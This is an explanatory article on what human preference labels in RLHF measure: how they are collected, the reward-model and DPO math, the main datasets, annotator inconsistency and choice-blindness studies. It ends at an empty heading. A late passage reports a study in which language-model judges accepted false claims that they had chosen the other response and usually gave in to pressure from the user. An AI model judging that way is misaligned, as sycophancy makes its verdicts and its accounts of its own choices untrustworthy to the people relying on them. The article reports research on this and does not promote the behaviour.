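# What human preference labels measure, and whether gaze and other attention signals can supplement them in training language models

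## How preference labels are collected and used in training

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person chose. AI companies collect these labels in large numbers and use them to train language models to produce responses more like the chosen ones. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, train a second model to predict which responses people will choose, and adjust the language model until its responses score well on the second model.

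Developers use human comparisons of answers because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. A newly pretrained language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, gives the example of a large Llama model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model produced the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling. People can see at once that this is a poor answer, but they would struggle to define a good one in code. Judging two answers is also easier than writing a good one, and Lambert gives this as the reason the data works as well as it does.

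### From the screen to the stored record

Anthropic published one of the fullest accounts of how preference labels are collected, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). An annotator (a person paid or asked to judge model responses) types any request that text can answer into a chat window, which then shows two responses, A and B. The annotator clicks a point on an eight-step scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, and the conversation continues from the chosen response. One conversation yields about four comparisons.

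The guidelines for annotators included an example in which a user who has a cat and has just got a dog asks how to introduce them. One response advises slow, controlled meetings, a safe space for each animal, and a vet or trainer if serious problems arise. Another states that 70 percent of homes with several pets have trouble and recommends feeding the animals side by side at every meal. According to the guidelines, the advice to go slowly is good, but the feeding advice is wrong and the statistic is invented. Otherwise Anthropic mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" meant. It did not expect much fact-checking, and annotators often preferred responses with dead web links.

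In a separate task, annotators tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, so anyone training a harmless model on those labels has to reverse them. At one early point, roughly 20 annotators had produced about 80 percent of the data.

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked four to nine responses at a time. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. But pairs from the same ranking are far from independent, and the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled them together and treated them as independent. Many developers now buy labels from vendors. Lambert describes a smaller contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and says buyers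 should expect to discard much of the early data.

Whatever the interface, each comparison produces a small record. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write it as (x, y₁, y₂, Z), where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and Z is 0 or 1 depending on which response the labeler chose. Training files usually hold the same information as a triple of prompt, chosen response and rejected response. For the pet owner, the triple would hold the question, the advice to go slowly (chosen) and the advice about feeding (rejected). "Chosen" means only that the labeler preferred that response to the other one, and both may be wrong.

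### From the record to a score

A reward model turns such triples into scores. It is usually a language model in which a small added layer outputs a single number for a prompt and response, in place of a prediction of the next word. To connect scores with choices, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It takes the chance of choosing one response over another to be a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

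$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response, y_r the rejected one, and r the score. The loss for one label is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the slow introduction 1.2 and the shared meals 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which gives a predicted probability of 0.69 that the annotator will choose the slow introduction, and a loss of 0.37 if they do. The predicted probability of choosing the shared meals is only 0.31, so that choice would give a loss of 1.17. Training changes the model's weights to lower the loss, and a surprising label has a larger effect because the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference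 has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. That magnitude is 0.31 for the expected choice and 0.69 for the unexpected one.

In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the preference probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give the same probability and loss as any other pair in which the first score is 0.8 higher, so scores cannot be compared across prompts.

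With this formula, the loss over many labels on the same pair is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing a response equals the share of annotators who chose it. A score difference of 0.8 therefore corresponds to 69 percent of annotators choosing the higher-scoring response, but it does not measure how much better any of them thought it was. Liu and colleagues model a careless label as a coin flip. If half the labels are coin flips and careful annotators choose the slow introduction 88 percent of the time, the overall share is again 69 percent. The score difference would be the same if all the annotators were attentive but had a weaker preference.

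Bai and colleagues checked the predicted probabilities against held-out choices and found them very accurate for helpfulness, but slightly underconfident when they mixed in the harmlessness data. This is good evidence that a reward model can learn to predict its annotators' choices, but it does not show that those choices are a sound target. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the annotators only about 63 percent of the time, and a person may not make the same choice when shown the same pair again.

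### From the score to the trained model

The language model being trained is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. No person judges the responses during these updates. Developers maximise the expected score minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence (a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as). Without the penalty, the policy can start producing text for which the reward model's scores are no longer reliable. Meta had a milder form of this problem. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that reward model accuracy drops quickly on responses unlike those in its training data, so the company gathered new labels every week on its latest model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train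 InstructGPT, limits the size of each update and uses an additional network to estimate the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops that network and instead samples several responses to one prompt, then compares each score with the group's average. If four responses score 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7 and the update favours the responses that scored 1.2 and 0.9.

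Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey, sums up the derivation: the best policy for the penalised objective above has a known form, and from that form one can read a reward off the policy's own probabilities. The reward of a response is β times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. Put into the Bradley-Terry loss, this gives

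$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

where π is the policy and π_ref the starting model. With β at 0.1, suppose training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3. The difference is 0.8 and the loss is 0.37, as before. DPO is much simpler to run. In its basic form it learns only from responses already in the file, while reinforcement learning can score new ones, and Lambert reports that reinforcement learning keeps winning out in practice despite its cost.

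### What the record leaves out

Both routes start from the same triple, and the triple is missing a good deal that the annotator knew or did:

- how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response
- whether the annotator was unsure
- the reasons for the choice
- which parts of the two responses the annotator read

Developers often record how strongly annotators prefer a response and then discard that information. Anthropic dropped every comparison at the weakest setting of its scale and weighted the rest equally, so slight and strong preferences received the same label. Song notes that some newer methods include graded strength in the loss, but a plain chosen-rejected pair remains the usual format.

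Doubt is harder to recover because interfaces tend to record it the same way as indifference. Llama 2's annotators could mark a response as "negligibly better/unsure", according to *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), which recounts Meta's procedure. An annotator who found two answers equally good and one who understood neither would both pick that option. Anthropic likewise instructed annotators to choose the middle of the scale when two responses were equally good or equally bad.

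OpenAI's contractors also recorded whether a response invented facts, broke the instructions or gave harmful advice, among other things. These notes do not show which fault decided the choice, and the reward model's loss does not use them. The triple of prompt, chosen response and rejected response also does not record how closely the annotator read. An annotator who stopped after the first sentence and one who checked every line produce identical records if they choose the same response. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert adds that the single score has to combine tone, format, length and taste with honesty and helpfulness, along with any influence the interface had on people's choices.

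### Five datasets

Much of the public research on preference labels uses a handful of datasets, and they differ in who did the judging.

HH-RLHF is the data Anthropic released from the work described above. For OASST1, volunteers around the world wrote the prompts and most of the replies, and also ranked the replies. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) used a voting rule to merge conflicting rankings into one order, and caution in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that a small number of very active users contributed a significant share of the data.

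For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA had at least three annotators rate each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report that agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 during the project and to 0.79 in the final data, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer guidelines account for part of the rise, but the team also kept only the three ratings closest to one another and excluded about half of all annotations. The final figure therefore reflects agreement in the filtered dataset more than agreement between annotators' initial ratings.

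GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback, so the dataset contains no human judgments. A processing error gave some poor responses top marks. Developers commonly pair the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one, and a reward model that fits the data well has learned to predict GPT-4's judgments. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, instead links each human judgment to the person who made it and to a survey of that person's background and stated preferences.

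| Dataset | Size | Who or what judged | Form of the judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | about 160,000 comparisons | crowdworkers on MTurk and Upwork | choice between two responses |
| OASST1 | 161,443 messages in 35 languages | over 13,500 volunteers | rankings, plus 461,292 quality ratings |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts, two responses each | about 1,000 annotators in the US | scores from 0 to 4 on five attributes |
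| UltraFeedback | about 64,000 prompts, four responses each | GPT-4 | scores and written critiques |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations | 1,500 participants from 75 countries | scores from 1 to 100 |

### Human labels in 2026

When ChatGPT appeared, RLHF was the central part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's book treats it as one part of post-training alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a maths answer or runs a test, without using human preferences. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 checkable prompts. Most of DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning, by contrast, used checkable reasoning problems, and its developers added reward models for general preferences in the last stage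 to refine the result. The developers of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 train nine or more specialist models and then combine their skills in one model.

AI feedback has also replaced many human labels. A language model can compare two responses, or grade one against a rubric written for that prompt, for less than a cent. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but heavily biased. He seems to understate the bias in human labels, since he warns in his chapter on preference data of annotators who reward length, formatting and agreement with their views.

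The amount of human data used to train the leading models is not public. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, found no figures for Anthropic after its first release. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that post-training now involves much more than human feedback, though human feedback is still central. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about it. Lambert adds that companies regard their human data as a major technical advantage, which would explain why they disclose so little.

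### Three questions about a choice

The triple leaves out what the annotator looked at, what influenced the choice, and what the annotator would say influenced it. Researchers can try to recover some of this information, but the three can differ. In the dog and cat example, an annotator might read the 70 percent figure three times because it looks odd, choose the other response for its cautious tone, and later explain that the chosen response was more accurate. An eye tracker would record the rereading. To detect the effect of tone, a researcher would have to change only the tone and see whether choices changed. An interview would elicit the explanation about accuracy, which could be sincere but mistaken.

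## Whether annotators give the same answer twice

An annotator who compares the two answers about the dog and the cat on Monday might choose differently on Thursday. Developers rarely show an annotator the same pair again, so the stored label would record only one of those choices. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree, and validity is the degree to which they measure what they are supposed to. An annotator who always picks the longer response is perfectly reliable, but the labels are a poor measure of helpfulness. Unreliable labels also fall short, because a choice that changes from day to day for no reason cannot reflect a settled preference.

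### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers found this problem decades ago. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many people seemed to be answering almost at random. Such answers became known as non-attitudes, because the person has no opinion on the question but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

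Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference data contain many answers of this kind. They draw on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people often have no existing ranking of the options and, when asked, construct a preference from whatever considerations come to mind. One sign of this is preference reversal. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic found in 1971 that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the gamble they had rejected. People also choose differently when the same odds are described as a 90 percent survival rate rather than a 10 percent mortality rate. They can also fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped the option they chose for another, which psychologists call choice blindness.

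A constructed preference, unlike a non-attitude, reflects something the person cares about. An annotator thinking about safety might choose the slow introduction of the dog and the cat, and the same annotator at the end of a tiring day might prefer the simpler feeding routine.

Even annotators with firm opinions may interpret the same question differently, a problem psychologists call measurement non-invariance. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, the first might reward factual detail about the pets while the second rewards reassurance. Asking again would not reveal the difference, because both would repeat their answers. To detect it, researchers have to interview annotators or check whether groups who otherwise answer alike diverge on one particular question. Anthropic's loose guidance on "helpful" left its labels open to this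 problem.

### Similar items, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets in which each person scored many items. In PRISM, participants scored responses from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then paired items scored by the same annotator if their prompts' embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences within annotators. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 percent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 pairs (35.7 percent) in PluriHarms.

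Many of those differences are not evidence of instability, because the similarity threshold applied to prompts, while PRISM participants scored responses. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that each opening prompt drew up to four responses from different models, and each later prompt drew two from the same model. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those had identical responses. In the other 70, the annotator was scoring different answers to the same prompt, so different scores are to be expected.

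The PluriHarms count has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt at graded levels of harm, so two similar prompts could deserve different ratings. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that four of the pairs differed in harm. On those four pairs, annotators rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 cases, and the count includes these sensible judgments among its 240 inconsistencies.

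Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of pairs, far above the pooled rate of 19.9 percent. Both figures could be right, because a pooled rate gives more weight to annotators with many pairs. Suppose one annotator is inconsistent on 9 of 90 pairs and two others are each inconsistent on 3 of 5. The pooled rate is 15 percent, but the median annotator's rate is 60 percent.

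More likely, the 56.4 percent median mostly reflects how often people gave clearly different scores to different answers to the same prompt. An appendix lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same 0.9 threshold, of which 54.9 percent were inconsistent, and the median probably comes from this larger pool. A typical participant wrote fewer than 20 prompts, so separately written prompts could hardly produce tens of thousands of near-identical pairs, whereas the different answers to PRISM's 8,011 opening prompts would give up to 48,066. The median is therefore weak support for the claim that a typical annotator is inconsistent more than half the time.

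### Exact repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 pairs to the 44 that had the same prompt, response and model. The two scores in each pair differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. They read each pair and sorted it by the most plausible cause of the difference.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one annotator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 | a friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
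| Constructed preference | 14 | a neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | a response that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | agreement that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person | 63, 85 |

These are much better evidence of unstable ratings, and no view of what makes a good answer explains the scores for the greeting. But Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, and do not report how many exact repeats received similar scores. As they acknowledge, the cases cannot show how common non-attitudes are.

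Annotators may have seen some of the repeats at the same time. PRISM showed two responses from the same model side by side in every turn after the first, and a model can produce the same short reply twice. One of the published examples is a reply to a thank-you message that mentions the user's questions about investing, which is unlikely to have appeared word for word in two separate conversations. Four of the nine published PRISM examples also include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, so another possible cause is that the annotator never moved the slider. Ghafouri and colleagues reply to the general charge of inattention that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, but an annotator can pass such checks and still not bother to score a duplicate greeting.

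The classification also depends heavily on the subject of the prompt. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from defining a non-attitude as a rating of content that gives no plausible basis for a preference. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, although the paper's main concern is judgments of that kind.

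### Changes of wording

Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of the seven PluriHarms pairs to be the same request in different words. Annotators' two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 observations, or 16.7 percent. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

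A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and those decisions are debatable. On average, annotators rated the reactor prompt about alarms 15 points higher than the other prompt in its pair, so many seem to have read the two requests differently. For a pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, both averages were 6.2, and only 5 percent of annotators gave the two questions ratings more than 30 points apart. Wording probably affects harm ratings, especially for technical requests that few annotators understand, but three pairs are too few to show how often. A follow-up survey with 15 participants and two pairs was too small to add much.

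### Consistency and severity

Inconsistency matters more when it skews ratings in one direction, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected from random sets of that person's ratings, so a ratio near 1 means that the ratings within a theme were as spread out as a random selection. Annotators with below-median ratios, the more consistent half, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. The correlation between the ratio and average harm rating was −0.65.

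The ratio, however, measures spread across different prompts, and Li and colleagues designed those prompts to vary in harm. An annotator who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to vary. Dividing by each person's own overall variance partly corrects for this, but not for someone who rates every prompt in a harmful theme near 100 and harmless prompts near 0. Suppose one annotator rates five self-harm prompts 92, 94, 96, 98 and 100, and another rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Both put the prompts in the same order. If the random variance is 1,000 for both, their ratios are 0.008 and 0.8, and the stricter annotator appears a hundred times more consistent. This effect could explain some or all of the link between consistency and severity.

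Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five annotators that decided by majority vote whether each prompt scored above 50 for harm. Their headline result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3 percent) flipped when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 (7.3 percent) flipped when they came only from the less consistent half. The headline figure appears to be the sum of the two. If so, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips only 11.3 percent of verdicts.

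Even that figure is hard to interpret without a comparison that removes half the annotators at random. Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, 64 percent of them at the middle three levels of harm, so a small change in the panel could reverse many verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

### Repeating the choice itself

Most preference labels are choices between two responses, and ratings can drift without changing a choice. An annotator who scores two responses 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next has lowered both scores by 20 points but still prefers the same response.

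Few studies have had people judge the same pair of answers twice, and those studies are small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten people returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the pairs (68 percent). The rate was 74 percent when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few pairs that difference could be chance. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so fewer than 32 percent may have been outright reversals. These participants were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. Paid annotators who judge subtle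 differences in answers to strangers' questions might well be less consistent.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that reversing the order of the two answers also changed human judgments in about a third of comparisons on difficult items. One model had written all the answers to each of these questions, so the differences between them were small.

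Asking in a different format also changes the answer. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants, who talked to four models and then both rated and ranked them. The highest-rated model was also the top-ranked one in 68.8 percent of trials, compared with 25 percent by chance. The mismatches in the other trials resemble the reversals Lichtenstein and Slovic found, although tied ratings could explain some of them. The participants' general views were steadier. When they saw the descriptions of good AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92 percent agreed that the text still reflected their preferences, but recognising one's own opinion is easier than producing it again.

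People can be more consistent when they are asked to describe responses. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. This is a looser standard than 15 points out of 100, since one point is a quarter of the scale's range. Still, the result suggests that much of the instability comes from deciding which response is better.

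### Agreement between annotators

Annotators who don't always give the same answer twice are unlikely to agree fully with one another. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares self-agreement with agreement between annotators on a task in which people identified techniques of social influence. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, annotators scored 0.44 against their own earlier labels and about 0.32 against one another. Some of the changed answers may have been improvements, since annotators can learn as they work.

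Published figures on agreement are modest for preferences between responses. Feng and colleagues cite rates for two evaluation projects, AlpacaFarm and MT-Bench. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares trained experts with annotators hired from the general public. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calculates weighted kappa for HelpSteer2 and for MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

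| Data | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| AlpacaFarm | 66% |
| MT-Bench | 63% |
| Experts and outside annotators, 209 pairs | 70%, or 77% without ties |
| MultiPref | weighted kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, all annotations | weighted kappa 0.39 |

Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, so 63 percent is not much above chance. Zhang and colleagues' figure for HelpSteer2 is far below the 0.79 NVIDIA reported because they restored the annotations NVIDIA had filtered out and measured agreement on preferences between responses rather than on ratings of single responses.

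Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between annotators comes from individual taste or unclear requests, so it need not mean that anyone made a mistake. They read samples of contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and assigned each pair one or more causes. Differences in length contributed to 38 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2, while factual and other errors contributed to 14 and 24 percent. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The two responses were 356 and 53 words long, and annotators could reasonably prefer either.

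But they inferred these causes from the text and did not ask the annotators to choose again. An annotator who picked the long answer might have picked the short one on another day. Disagreement is better evidence of differing values if both people would repeat their choices, or if their backgrounds help to predict them. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. Annotators' traits alone explained 2.3 percent of the variance in ratings, or 6.9 percent when the model included interactions between traits. Features of the prompts explained 27 percent. Values and experience affect these judgments, but the traits they measured leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

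### Would more labels be enough?

A defender of current practice can point out that the Bradley-Terry model does not assume perfectly consistent annotators. If someone prefers a response 80 percent of the time and each choice is independent, they will give the same answer twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of cases, the same rate that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports. The model would represent that 80 percent preference as a score difference of 1.39. Random errors also matter less as labels accumulate, because labels chosen at random shrink the lead of the response that careful annotators favour but do not reverse it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this, and agree that training on weak but real preferences can be reasonable.

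They object that a noise model can treat very different situations as the same. A repeat rate of 68 percent would also arise if annotators had fixed preferences on 36 percent of pairs and flipped a coin on the other 64 percent. In that case most labels would contain no information, and a developer would do better to find and remove them. One repeat per pair cannot distinguish this from a weak preference on every pair, but several more repeats could, and slow responses might also help.

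Collecting more labels also doesn't correct errors that all go in the same direction. If one wording makes a dangerous request sound milder, a thousand annotators who read that wording will give a precise estimate of its harm that is too low. A model that accounts for wording could correct this, but only if the data include the same request worded in several ways.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models learn which pairs annotators disagree about. Standard models favoured one response about as strongly on these pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote. The researchers then trained models to predict a range of scores for each response, and these were better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a model can learn that people disagree about a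 response, but not whether each person would give the same answer again.

Checking whether annotators give the same answer twice requires repeated questions. Liu and colleagues propose judging annotators by their agreement with themselves, since an expert may legitimately prefer a different response from other annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to identify only the least reliable people. With 20 repeats, the estimate for an annotator with a true self-agreement rate of 68 percent has a standard error of about ten percentage points. With 500 repeats across the whole dataset, the standard error of the overall rate would be about two points. Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM and PluriHarms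 because the more widely used preference datasets lack repeated items.

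## Whether annotators can say what they chose and why

A developer who wants more information than the label contains can ask the annotator to explain the choice. Someone who preferred the response that advised introducing the dog and the cat slowly might say that the other response invented a statistic. That explanation would be useful if true, but people can be mistaken about why they chose something, even when they explain it seconds later.

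Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gathered the classic evidence on whether people can explain their choices in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the pair they thought was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. In another experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

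Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a choice by naming a plausible cause, rather than by remembering how they made it. Their explanations are therefore right only when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice. On this account, an annotator who disliked an invented statistic would probably say so, while one who chose a response because it was on the right of the screen would give some other reason. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and that, to avoid looking foolish, some shoppers in one of their studies may have denied that position affected their choice.

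The stocking experiment compared groups, so it could not show which individuals had given a false explanation. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested individuals by secretly switching their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People objected immediately in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13 percent. In the rest, they usually explained the choice they had not made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as they showed when explaining real choices. Some praised features that only the swapped-in face had, while others described the face they had really chosen. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something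 can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented this method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

### Swapped responses

Wu (2026) tried the same trick on preference annotation in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. After half of the choices, participants saw a single response on a new page, presented as the one they had selected, and were asked to justify it. In four of these cases per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

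Participants objected on 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91 percent of the swaps went unreported. The objections came from 11 people. One participant had chosen a response that referred to the planet Venus to explain why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed a response that instead called Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu used language models to sort the justifications by which response they described, then checked the results by hand.

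| What the justification described | Trials | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The swap itself | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response the person had chosen | 69 (34.5%) | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| The swapped-in response | 42 (21%) | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither in particular | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

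The 91 percent figure therefore combines different behaviours. In 42 trials, people clearly gave reasons for a choice they had not made. In 69, they gave reasons that fitted their real choice, although the page showed the other response. Some may have written from memory without rereading the page. The vague justifications could reflect either behaviour, or a wish to finish quickly. Some pairs may have been hard to tell apart, because Wu excluded only those whose wording was almost identical.

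People may also notice a swap without reporting it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between colour photographs and swapped 8 of each person's 30 choices. Participants reported 56 percent of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs, they identified 115 of the 138 they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, as pupils do when people are surprised. Many said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

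With black-and-white photographs of faces, a second group of 23 people identified only 20 of 68 unreported swaps. Everyone who answered when asked whether they had noticed the trick said they had, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had just told them about it. How often people really miss a swap seems to depend on how memorable the options are, and nobody has run the same memory test with pairs of AI responses. In Wu's study, nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end.

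### Why a missed swap is not a wrong label

Wu argues that the training signal is corrupted whether annotators miss a swap or notice it and stay silent. But the swap came after the annotator had compared both responses and picked one, and a normal pipeline would have stored that pick. The study therefore did not measure how often labels are wrong.

People who fail to notice a swap may still have had a real preference. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how sympathetic faces looked, then showed them some of their ratings altered by three points out of ten. People missed about 41 percent of the alterations. When later asked for their original ratings, they gave the altered number in only 3 percent of cases.

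Wu's first experiment shows that the reasons annotators write after choosing may describe whatever is on the screen, and that annotators cannot be relied on to catch reversed labels by reviewing their own choices. Missed reversals could matter in practice, because software faults do reverse labels. Wu notes that correcting the processing error in UltraFeedback changed which response the scores favoured in nearly half of all examples.

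Telling annotators that they chose a response they had rejected could also affect their later labels. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, cite evidence that people come to like a rejected option more after an experimenter presents it as their choice. This could happen in preference annotation only if the interface misreported choices while annotators were still labeling.

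### Language models told they chose the other response

Since developers often replace annotators with language models, Wu ran a similar test on fifteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. The next message falsely stated that the model had chosen the other response and asked what made that response stronger. Nine models went along with the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six did so in 4 to 33 percent.

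The test was easier for the models than for the annotators, because a model's earlier answer was still in the conversation. Wu then repeated the test with a first answer that was only a letter, without reasons. Four models became significantly more likely to accept the false claim, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six others still rejected almost every false claim. Wu writes in the abstract that blindness rises to over 50 percent when the reasoning is missing, but this is true of at most four of the fifteen models.

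Open pressure had a much larger effect. When the message correctly named the model's choice but said the other response was much better and urged it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91 percent of the time. Many of the same models had corrected the false claim, so this is sycophancy rather than a failure to recall the choice. That is a good reason to record an automated judge's verdict before challenging it. In most training pipelines nobody replies to the judge's single verdict, so neither result gives an error rate for AI labels.

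### Training on flipped labels

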